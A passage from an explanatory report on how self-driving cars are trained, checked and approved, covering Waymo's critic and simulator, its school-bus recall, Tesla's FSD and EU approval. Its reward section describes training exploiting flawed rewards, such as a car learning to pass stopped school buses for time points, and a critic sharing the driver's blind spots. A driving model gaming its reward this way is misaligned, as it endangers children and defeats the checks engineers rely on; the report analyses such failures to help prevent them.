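| Flags the second model keeps | 38 | 80 | 32% | 10 |

Both methods lose a few near misses. The second method also works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both mistake a plastic bag blowing across the road for a child, the second model will keep that false alarm.

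Simulation generates too many flags to check them all by hand. At the same false-alarm rate, ten billion simulated miles would produce ten million false alarms, enough to occupy about 400 people for a year. Waymo's engineers look only at the most complex cases. Training on every flag without filtering could teach a car to brake for no reason, because 99% of the corrections would change driving that was fine.

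The problem gets harder as the driving improves. If near misses become ten times rarer, there are four a week among 4,000 false alarms, and only 0.1% of flags are real. To keep that share at 1%, the critic must cut its false alarms to 400 a week, so it needs another nine of reliability for each one the driving gains.

Reviewing flags also can't reveal what the critic missed. If it overlooks 4 of the 40 near misses, they remain among four million miles of apparently normal driving, and a person watching random recordings at 20 mph would need about 50,000 hours to come across one. Engineers can plant known near misses in the logs and count how many the critic finds, but this tests only the kinds they have thought of. To learn about other kinds, they depend on reports from people such as passengers, police officers and other road users. Waymo uses feedback from riders and communities alongside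 its critic.

### When the reward is wrong

A critic that supplies the reward can do more damage than one that only searches logs, because training changes the driving to earn a higher score from the critic. *AI Finds A Way (2026)* divides reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, into two overlapping kinds. Either the reward is flawed, or the reward is reasonable but the training environment has a loophole, such as simulated drivers who always give way. Engineers fix the first by changing the reward and the second by repairing the simulator.

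A reward can be flawed because it leaves something out. Suppose a car earns one point for every ten seconds it saves and loses 1,000 points for a collision. Driving past a stopped school bus saves 20 seconds, which earns two points. If one such pass in 10,000 hits a child, the expected penalty is only 0.1 points, so passing the bus gains 1.9 points on average and training favours it. Raising the collision penalty above 20,000 points would reverse this, but might make the car too cautious to join a busy road. A separate penalty for passing stopped school buses works better, but only if the designers think to include it.

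Even when the reward is complete, a critic can be accurate enough to grade driving but too inaccurate to supply the reward for training. Suppose a critic wrongly gives high marks to one dangerous path in 1,000. An engineer who checks 100 dangerous paths at random has about a 90% chance of finding no errors. Reinforcement learning that tries 10,000 dangerous paths will come across about ten that the critic overrates, and will make the car more likely to take them.

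One response is to keep the reward simple. *CaRL (2025)* argues that rewards with many terms need careful balancing and encourage shortcuts. Its reward is mainly for completing the route, with deductions for breaking rules. With small batches of training data, an existing planner, Roach, did worse when trained with this reward than with its original, more complex one. With batches four times as large, Roach did better with the simple reward. The final model beat Roach by 42 points and another planner, Think2Drive, by 57 on a simulated driving test scored out of 100. Much of the gain may come from the larger-scale training that the simple reward made possible.

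But parts of good driving are hard to put in a formula. Dolgov told Collison that a Waymo shouldn't normally double-park, although it may be acceptable for a quick drop-off. Researchers have therefore begun to train vision-language models to judge driving as people do. For *DriveCritic (2025)*, people compared two possible paths through the same scene, one of which a human driver had taken.

| What the choice was about | Pairs in the test set | People preferred the human driver's path |
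|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane or making progress | 663 | 91.7% |
| Progress only | 503 | 60.4% |

The researchers then trained a model to predict these choices. They gave GPT-5 each pair with the answer and had it write a justification for their model to learn from. They then used reinforcement learning to reward their model for making the same choices as people.

The 60% figure suggests that there is often no clear right answer about how briskly to drive, so a reward learned from such choices will be noisy. The human path was also preferred in 78% of all pairs, so a judge could score 78% just by recognising which path a human drove, without understanding why it was better. Such a judge would be of little use for grading a driverless car, where neither path comes from a human.

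*DriveReward (2026)* argues that human preferences alone are not enough, because driving, unlike conversation, has explicit measures of quality. A collision is bad even if the people comparing two paths overlook it. The paper proposes a vision-language model that chooses among possible paths and supplies a reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* combines a written reward with human judgement in another way. Engineers write a reward and train a model on it. People then compare the model's behaviour with that of a trusted reference model, and the method lowers the reward only where it was too high. In the school-bus example, people would prefer the car that waits, and the correction would remove the points for passing the bus without making the car more timid elsewhere. This works only if people compare the two cars at a school bus, so the method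 can't repair an omission that nobody encounters.

### One foundation model for all three

Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds its driver, simulator and critic by adapting copies of the same foundation model to each task, so all three may inherit the same gaps. If the foundation model has never learned to recognise a certain pattern of flashing lights, the driver may ignore it, the simulator may rarely produce it, and the critic may not flag the mistake when the car drives on.

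The formula for two sensing channels with related failures also applies to the driver and its critic. If their failures had a correlation of 0.6, like those of the small image classifiers, the critic would miss about 60% of the driver's failures. Waymo hasn't published how often its critic misses them.

There are still good reasons for the driver, simulator and critic to share a foundation model. The driver has to predict what a pedestrian will do, the simulator has to generate that behavior, and the critic has to judge whether the car responded sensibly. Dolgov told Collison that these tasks need the same basic understanding, and that improving the foundation model benefits all three. A critic built separately might model traffic less accurately. If it missed 30% of the driver's failures, it would be worse than a shared one that missed 20%, however independent its errors were.

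*Judge, Then Drive (2026)* goes further than Waymo by having a single model both propose the driving and criticise it. This can work because judging a path is often easier than producing one. A critic that reads logs can also use information from later in the drive. If the car missed a pedestrian at 25 metres but detected them at five, the critic can use the later detection to work out that the car should have braked earlier.

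Hindsight helps the critic only if something later in the recording reveals the error. If a car fails to stop for a school bus's flashing lights but hits nobody, the recording may contain no hard braking or near miss for the critic to detect.

### The school buses

U.S. drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses.

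Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature that kept cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way, so the feature overrode the more important requirement to stay stopped and the car drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

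The tests before release evidently didn't stop this version. The filing doesn't mention the critic, so it is unclear whether the critic missed the behaviour, rated it acceptable, or never encountered it in simulation. Waymo's monitoring on the road picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating why such events had become more common. A rising count of the same event is easier to notice than a single event among thousands of flags.

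NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. Its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its investigation on 17 October, describes a case in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Because the fleet was driving two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been similar cases.

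Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation" according to its filing, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had complained that the cars were still passing its buses. Reuters reported that five of the district's cases happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates, though some of those cars may not yet have had the final fix. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's defects office, put the district's total at 19. Education Week (2026) reported 23 by late January, and the district said that violations had continued after the recall.

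Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations. In this one situation, they served the critic's purpose of finding violations, and they did not use any model from Waymo's cars. In cities whose buses have no cameras, similar violations could easily go unreported.

One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it. On 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software had been right to stop and check, and the error was the assistant's, so retraining the driving model alone would not have prevented this violation.

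In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covers the other cases either, because in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly slow down. Waymo told an Austin television station that it had since collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". That suggests the cars sometimes had trouble recognising the signals, and a critic built on the same foundation model might have the same trouble. Koopman also argues that the failed fixes cast doubt on how Waymo validates its software. At the least, the tests used to approve the November fix didn't cover all the ways the cars could fail.

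Koopman also compares the cars with Austin's human drivers. The district had recorded 24 violations by about 200 Waymos, or 12 per 100 cars, while he puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1 per 100. But the robotaxi fleet drives two million miles a week, and NHTSA estimates it has 2,000 vehicles, so each covers about 52,000 miles a year, roughly five times a private car's 10,000. Per mile, the Waymos would have committed a little over twice as many violations as human drivers. This estimate is crude, because robotaxis may meet more school buses, but it doesn't support the idea that the Waymos were better.

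In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

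Neither statement gives a failure rate. The fix was fully installed eight weeks after the first known case. Almost a year has passed since then, during which the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. Allowing for school holidays, the cars may have driven about seven times as far on school days after the fix as in those eight weeks. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile would still have fallen by about 80%. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and citations cover only violations that somebody saw and reported.

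Judging the cars requires knowing how many stopped school buses they met and how many they passed. Showing that they pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a violation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company had first learned of each incident. The second answer would show how many violations Waymo's own monitoring had found before a bus camera or a reporter did.

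## Whether driver assistance can be improved into full autonomy

Waymo built its simulator and critic for cars that drive without a human driver, whereas Tesla wants to improve its driver-assist system, FSD (Supervised), until nobody has to supervise it. FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to Tencent Technology.

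When Collison suggested that the two approaches would meet in the middle, Dolgov replied, "I don't believe we will." He thinks it is deceptive to place driver assistance and full autonomy on one scale of difficulty, and he called the step between them "a qualitative jump". He didn't say the step was impossible, and he granted that work on driver assistance helps. In its August post, Waymo more bluntly called an improved driver-assistance system "a false summit", a point that looks like the top of a climb but isn't.

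| Point in dispute | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The hardest parts of the two products | Very different | Much the same, so one model can serve both |
| Miles driven under supervision | Hide situations that only a driverless car reveals | Supply rare events that no smaller fleet would meet |
| Cameras alone | Enough for driver assistance, but safety stops improving too early for full autonomy | Enough for both |

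The companies do agree that reliability is the obstacle. On Tesla's July earnings call, as reported in Sina Finance's *Full text* (2026), Musk described reaching 99.999% as the only real constraint on the robotaxi service. He did not say whether he was counting miles, trips, or something else. One failure per 100,000 miles would be a looser standard than human drivers' rate of injury crashes, while one per 100,000 trips would be stricter.

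### Problems that a supervised car leaves to the driver

Tesla's executives have named several problems that a driver handles in the company's supervised cars but that a robotaxi must handle itself. In April, according to Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, said a robotaxi must not get stuck, block an intersection or drop people off in slightly the wrong place. In July Musk added that it must not get stranded where there is no phone signal, which is one reason Tesla is putting satellite internet in the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel.

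The best evidence that driver assistance and full autonomy have different requirements comes from Hardware 3, an older Tesla computer. Tesla once thought it would support unsupervised driving, but Musk said in April that it cannot, because it has one-eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. Upgrading a car means replacing its cameras as well as its computer. Yet Tesla planned to give the same cars a compressed version of its current supervised software, so it judged the computer good enough when a driver is supervising.

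That supports Waymo's conclusion more than its claim of a qualitative difference. A shortage of memory bandwidth is a difference of degree, and Tesla could fix it by fitting a better computer. Dolgov would be right about a qualitative difference if most of the dangerous failures left in a driverless car came from problems that developers of supervised systems never had to solve, such as choosing a safe place to stop after a computer fault. Neither company has published a breakdown of failures by cause.

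Waymo and Tesla both have a stake in whether driver assistance can be improved into full autonomy. If one led smoothly to the other, any carmaker with enough customers could follow Waymo into its market. Tesla sold unsupervised driving in advance to owners of Hardware 3 cars. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on the October call, the company passed over a highly ranked question about when those owners would learn whether they can upgrade for free.

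### What supervised miles can and can't supply

Tesla's case for its fleet rests on how far it drives. Early in 2026, Tesla's customers were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD, about 35 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars covered. At those rates, Tesla's customers would encounter a situation that comes up once in 100 million miles about every five days, and Waymo's cars would encounter it about twice a year. In April, Elluswamy said that customers were about to pass ten billion miles in total, enough for around a hundred such encounters. He also said that Tesla monitors measurements from the whole fleet to work on rare situations.

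This is an advantage for training. If a barbecue grill falls off a truck and the driver swerves around it, the recording contains both the rare event and a good response to it. Tesla can also collect such recordings from cars driven by hand. It still has to find the useful recordings, but it has far more of them.

The recording is less useful for judging whether the software could have managed alone, and some of the driver's help is too slight to recognize as help. If the car hesitates at a junction and the driver taps the accelerator, the log shows a normal crossing, but a driverless car might have sat there until another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo probably means this kind of help when it writes that people may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations.

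In principle, a company can recover much of the missing information by simulating what would have happened if the software had stayed in control after each takeover. Suppose again that drivers take over every 500 miles, or 2,000 times per million miles. If fewer than 1 in 2,000 takeovers prevented a crash, the software has less than one safety-relevant failure per million miles, not counting the crashes that drivers failed to prevent. By the zero-failure bound, engineers could show that the rate is this low by simulating 6,000 randomly chosen takeovers and finding no crashes. Tesla's customers would produce that many takeovers in under four hours, although a fair sample would have to cover every season and region.

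The simulation is the hard part. If it wrongly turned 1 in 1,000 harmless takeovers into a crash, that error alone would add two apparent failures per million miles. If its simulated pedestrians always got out of the way, it would miss real failures. So a supervised fleet can provide good evidence about driverless reliability only if the company already has an accurate simulator and a way to judge the results. Waymo did this for its test operators' takeovers in Phoenix. Tesla has published nothing similar for its customers' takeovers.

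Tesla's conduct suggests that it doesn't consider customer miles enough to establish safety either. In April, a shareholder asked why Tesla didn't deploy thousands of robotaxis to speed up its safety validation. Elluswamy answered that Tesla was enlarging its own test fleet across the United States as well as using customers' data, and Musk said that rigorous validation was the limiting factor in expansion. Musk also expected to release unsupervised driving to customers region by region, because some cities have unusual intersections, poor road markings or difficult weather.

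The data don't carry over perfectly between Tesla's own models, either. Musk said in July that the Cybercab has a new chassis, so Tesla was fitting some with steering wheels and pedals to gather miles in them before a wide release.

Tesla could test the fleet-data argument better than anyone. It could use supervised logs to predict how often the software would fail alone in a given city, then remove the drivers and compare the prediction with the actual failure rate. It has had both supervised and driverless cars on the road since January 2026 but has not published this comparison. Waymo is not neutral either. Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour its head start.

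### One model, two products

Tesla has said for at least a year that FSD, its customer product, and its robotaxi share their technology. According to a summary in *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of Tesla's earnings call published in Taiwan, the two versions had largely the same architecture. *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), which introduces a talk Elluswamy gave that October, describes one set of models behind both.

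The robotaxis and customers' cars share an architecture but run different software. By July 2026 the robotaxis were using an early form of version 15, with about 40% of its planned improvements. Elluswamy said in October that customers would get the robotaxis' software with version 15, "somewhere around Q2 next year". *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) gives the same target for when the first customer-owned cars will carry paying passengers, and adds that Tesla has not explained the earnings or the insurance.

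Tesla's date for unsupervised driving has slipped. On a call in April, Musk guessed that customers would get it in the fourth quarter of 2026. He called version 14.3 of the software the last piece of the puzzle, but described version 15 as a complete overhaul that would make an already safe system safer. The delay doesn't prove that driver assistance can't be improved into full autonomy, since Waymo's project also took far longer than its founders hoped. But Tesla is replacing both the computer and the software architecture, which goes beyond refining its driver-assistance product.

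Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, makes the most explicit case for a shared model. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that training the shared base model accounts for more than 99% of the cost, time and effort, and that adapting it to one manufacturer's sensors accounts for the rest. Wayve is starting with driver assistance, which Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* says will be in Nissans from 2027. Kendall wants to move next to cars that let the driver look away, and then to robotaxis. In Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* (2026), he calls a world in which every vehicle can drive itself "clearly the steady state".

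Wayve's evidence shows that one model can learn to drive in many places, which Waymo doesn't dispute. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to get within 10% of its best performance, and each later market took less. Kendall says that safety and smoothness carried over well to new countries, while road signs and local rules did not. But these results don't measure how often the model would crash without a supervisor. Kendall himself says that Wayve can't just add data and hope the model's hallucinations go away, and that the architecture has to be safe by design.

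He also admits he has a commercial reason to believe in one model. Building a separate network for every application would overload the company.

Mobileye's products suggest that a driver-assistance system could become part of a driverless one, but that most of the extra nines would come from what is added to it. Mobileye sells carmakers a supervised system that relies mainly on cameras, and it has designed eyes-off and driverless versions that add radar and lidar. This resembles the two-channel design that Weast described in 2020. The camera channel can go on sale first with a human as its backup, and a second channel can later replace the human.

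A model that is good enough to drive alone can also be sold as driver assistance, with a human supervising, and Dolgov expects Waymo's driving system to reach privately owned cars eventually. But he objects to starting with driver assistance, the easier product, and assuming that steady improvement will lead to full autonomy.

By the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven two million miles without anyone in the driver's seat, using software that grew out of a driver-assistance product. That refutes the strongest version of the objection, that driver assistance can never be developed into a driverless system, which Dolgov was careful not to claim. Two million miles is too few to show how many nines of reliability this approach can reach.

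### Where camera-only driving might stop improving

Early progress can be rapid even if Dolgov's argument about sensors is right. Suppose better software can prevent some of a car's failures, but not those that happen because the cameras don't capture the danger in time. In this invented example, the preventable failures fall tenfold with each software improvement, while the camera failures stay at one per million miles.

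| Avoidable failures per million miles | Failures from the cameras' limit | Total | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

The first step gains almost one nine, and an engineer looking only at that step would see no sign of a limit. The last step takes an equally large improvement in the software but gains about a quarter of a nine. In the talk that Electrek reported, Dolgov warned against picking the technology with the fastest early progress and assuming it will keep improving at the same rate.

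Dolgov gave examples in which cameras recorded almost nothing useful: people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a dark road, children chasing dogs across an unlit street, and a leaf stuck to a lens. In each night scene, lidar showed the people clearly. The examples prove that such situations exist, but the height of the ceiling depends on how common they are, and Dolgov gave no figures for that.

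The limit that sensors place on safety also depends on how the car drives. If the software takes half a second to react, a car doing 65 mph needs about 75 metres to stop, and a car doing 45 mph needs about 39. Suppose the cameras can detect a person on an unlit road at 40 metres. A camera-only car can avoid hitting that person by keeping to 45 mph, and it can stop operating in a dust storm. Kendall says Wayve's cars already slow down in fog to match what they can see. Weak sensing can therefore reduce a car's speed and availability instead of its safety, though customers may not accept a robotaxi that drives that slowly on a freeway every night.

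A supervising driver doesn't raise this ceiling much, because the driver's eyes fail in the same darkness and dust. Dolgov's reason for accepting cameras in driver assistance is instead that roughly matching human performance is good enough for such a product.

Kendall largely agrees with him. He thinks cameras can reach human level but wants radar and lidar to go beyond it, and says that a set of all three now costs under $2,000. He also says that human error causes at least 95% of accidents. If a camera-only car avoided all of those and caused none of its own, its crash rate would be a twentieth of the human rate, a bigger reduction than Waymo's current 82% for injury crashes. This calculation is far too generous, because many of the errors are other drivers' mistakes, and failing to see somebody in the dark may also count as an error. But it shows that a car with human-level vision could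 be much safer than the average driver, because it would never be driven drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Camera-only cars may therefore be able to become safer than Waymo implies.

The 380,000 miles Elluswamy cited from Tesla's robotaxi record show that cameras can support some driverless service, in some places and at some speeds. They are far too few to support his claim in July that the record had already proved lidar, radar and detailed maps unnecessary. Waymo's evidence for combining cameras, lidar and radar is also thin. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better when all three worked together than when the company removed one or more, but that doesn't show whether the combination reduces crashes.

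A proper test would train the same driving model with and without lidar and radar, on growing amounts of data, and compare the failures in closed-loop driving at each stage. If the camera-only model's improvement slowed first, that would support Dolgov's view. Waymo could run this test, and perhaps has, but it has not published such results. Waymo and Tesla have opposing interests in the outcome, because Waymo has committed to the more expensive sensors and Tesla has millions of camera-only cars.

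### Simulators and critics at companies that sell driver assistance

Dolgov told Collison that a driver-assistance product may not need a simulator or a critic, but the companies that sell such products, or are about to, have built simulators.

In October 2025, Tesla presented its World Simulator, a neural network that generates continuous views from several cameras. Longport, an investment platform, reports that Tesla can use it for closed-loop evaluation, to recreate dangerous scenes and to create extreme ones. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) describes this kind of simulation and the scale of Tesla's data as core to the company's approach.

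Longport also repeats a claim that the simulator gives the AI the equivalent of 500 years of human driving in a day. If a year of driving is 10,000 miles, that is five million miles, a quarter of what Tesla's customers drove with FSD each day in early 2026. The simulator is useful because Tesla can choose what happens in it, evidently not because Tesla needs it for more miles.

In 2018, Wayve put a driving model on the road that had been trained inside a learned simulator. That simulator had only 100,000 adjustable values and produced images of 30 by 3 pixels. Its successor, GAIA, generates views from several cameras and other sensors, and engineers can control the road users in the scene. Kendall said that a perfect simulator would amount to solving self-driving, and that one of the field's main open problems is measuring quickly whether a new version has become worse at something. Wayve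 also does the searching part of a critic's job by automatically grouping its recordings to find unusual events and situations that its model handles badly.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls the safe evaluation of driving models in rare situations "a critical bottleneck". Nvidia, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, shares Waymo's objection to simulators reconstructed from recorded streets, so OmniDreams generates the street in real time instead. In an Nvidia demonstration, the company's driving model Alpamayo 1 drives through a generated scene, and a person can also steer through one.

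| Company | Simulator | Product it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | World Simulator | Probably both, since FSD and the robotaxi share their models |
| Wayve | GAIA | Probably both, with driver assistance on sale first |
| Nvidia | OmniDreams | Not specified; described for autonomous vehicles in general |

The entries include the word "probably" because none of the companies has said which simulation tests a supervised release must pass and which apply only to a driverless one. They also haven't described a critic like Waymo's.

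This doesn't refute Dolgov, because all three companies want full autonomy and would build simulators even if their supervised products didn't need them. When the two kinds of product share a model, the supervised one also benefits from work meant for the driverless one. And Nvidia profits from the computing that simulation requires, whichever product the simulation is for.

Whether a company needs a simulator to test driver assistance depends on the kind of failure. For failures that develop slowly, a few weeks of road testing can be enough. Testing for a pedestrian who steps out too suddenly for many drivers to react requires 15,000 encounters. A crew that staged 100 a day with a dummy on a test track would take 150 days, and might have to start again with the next software version. A company could do this without a simulator, but it would struggle if it updated its software every few weeks.

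The critic is easier to do without, because a driver-supervised product trained only by imitation needs no automatic reward, and a fairly crude search model may be enough to find the important takeovers.

A company that sold only supervised driving, and had no plans to remove the driver, would be a better test of Dolgov's claim. It could train a basic learned model on recordings alone and check it on roads and test tracks. If its cars then had no more serious crashes per mile than its rivals' cars on the same kinds of road, the simulator and critic would be useful but not necessary for driver assistance. If its cars did worse, mainly in sudden situations, even driver assistance would need at least the simulator.

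## How the decision to release a learned driving model is made

After training a new driving model and testing it in a simulator, a company has to decide whether to install it in its cars. For driver assistance, the company has to show that the driver and the software are safe together, while for a robotaxi it has to show that the car is safe by itself.

### Approving the driver and the software together

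In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The main rules for driver assistance are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets vehicle rules for Europe and some countries elsewhere.

The central requirement is controllability, the likelihood that somebody can avoid harm once a hazard has arisen. For a software failure, that is roughly one minus the driver's miss rate. The manufacturer has to design the system so that a driver can step in safely at any moment, allowing for reaction time, and explain the design to the authority. For example, the manufacturer might limit how sharply the software can steer. But the regulation sets no maximum miss rate, so an authority can't use the regulation to calculate how often the software may fail.

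The car must also monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, these are the latest times at which it must respond to a driver who looks away:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance covered at 25 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | 56 m | 145 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 89 m | 232 m |
| 13 seconds | Alert telling the driver to take control | 145 m | 378 m |
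| 18 seconds | The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 201 m | 523 m |

Carmakers can set shorter times, but none of these warnings would come soon enough when a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus and the driver has 1.4 seconds to start braking. The safety operator in Tempe looked down for about five seconds before looking up on her own, so a system that only just met the limits might never have warned her. The warnings mainly protect against longer lapses. According to the regulation itself, monitoring can't detect a driver whose mind has wandered, and drivers tend to supervise less as a system improves.

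Authorities audit the manufacturer's documents, and the car has to pass tests on a track and on public roads. After release, the manufacturer must report any collision that injured someone badly enough to need medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on in the five seconds before it. It also sends a yearly report with the distance driven, the number of such collisions and how often drivers ignored every warning. The manufacturer doesn't have to report takeovers, so an authority can't work out how often the software fails unless the two agree to add them.

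### Tesla's application in Europe

FSD (Supervised) lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and can begin manoeuvres by itself. The 2024 text left its sections on both features blank, to be filled in by later rules. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules but offers equivalent safety. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave provisional approval on 10 April 2026, and twelve other EU countries have recognised it. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* reports that Slovenia did so without running its own tests.

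Approval for the whole EU requires the votes of at least 15 member states with 65% of the population. Tesla had hoped for a vote on 6 October 2026, but the committee of member states did not hold one. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, reported beforehand that the agenda set aside 25 minutes for further discussion. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, confirms that neither of the committee's two discussions of Tesla's system led to a vote.

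Several things have happened since:

- In early October, Germany's transport minister backed a quick approval, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*.
- Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, described emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000.
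- In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. The system may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*.
- On 4 December, Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported that France would vote in favour.

The committee may vote on 15 December. Jakobi reports that everyone involved still thinks further technical changes are needed, and that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails. In Europe, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving instead of Full Self-Driving.

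The change to the speed margin matters most to people outside the car. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 50% over the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance, and one going 10% over needs 1.21 times. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, had argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the feature was illegal. Regulation 171 lets a driver choose a speed above the limit but forbids a default margin over it. Tesla's margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, presumably to meet this objection.

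Tesla also agreed to warn inattentive drivers sooner. After people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether the company's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos suggest that the monitoring can fail, but they don't show how often, because nobody knows how many trips went unfilmed.

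Tesla says its dashboard is among the key evidence behind the Dutch approval, according to Euronext's *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. The dashboard's crash rates cover the driver and the software together, and regulators are judging that combination. The bigger problem with these rates is that people use FSD on easier roads.

### The safety case for a car without a driver

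A company that wants to remove the driver usually presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The structure lets a reviewer challenge each step. For example, the company might claim that the car is safe around pedestrians hidden by buses. It would then need to show how often such pedestrians appear, how often the software fails to avoid them, and why its simulator's results are reliable.

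Waymo carries out a readiness review before releasing safety-relevant software updates, entering new areas or introducing new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The review's twelve criteria come from *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
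| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and driving too slowly |
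| Rules of the road | Violations per mile or success rates per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for closing them |
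| Field safety | Monitoring of the cars in service |

Several of these apply to the pedestrian behind the bus. In the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. The predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would otherwise have happened, and reviewers compare it with a human benchmark. They also assess the results for pedestrians separately, so poor performance at bus stops is harder to miss when the motorway results are good.

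At Waymo, the expert responsible for each method writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior leaders then recommends whether to release it, and the Safety Board decides. The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower them for a version that has just missed them. No criterion outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues say a single event has blocked a release before.

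Waymo bases the final decision on a judgement across all twelve criteria, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully numerical sum of the risks unachievable at present. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) instead adds up the risks across scenarios, as a failure budget does, but also weights each crash by the harm it would do. Outsiders could compare such a total with the human rate, but it would be only as good as the guesses about the rarest scenarios. A judgement can allow for weak estimates, but outsiders can't check it, especially as Favarò and colleagues describe what Waymo's reviewers ask but give none of its targets, so readers can't tell which answers would stop a release.

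The software that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses evidently got through a review of this kind, although the seventh criterion is obeying the rules of the road. Monitoring in service, the twelfth criterion, later revealed the flaw.

### Removing people in stages

Robotaxi companies usually start in a new area with a test driver at the wheel. They then remove the driver and carry employees before opening the service to the public. Employees know they are riding in a test and can report awkward drop-offs or needless stops. But they can't brake for a pedestrian from the back seat, so people outside the car face the full risk as soon as the test driver is removed, even while only employees are riding.

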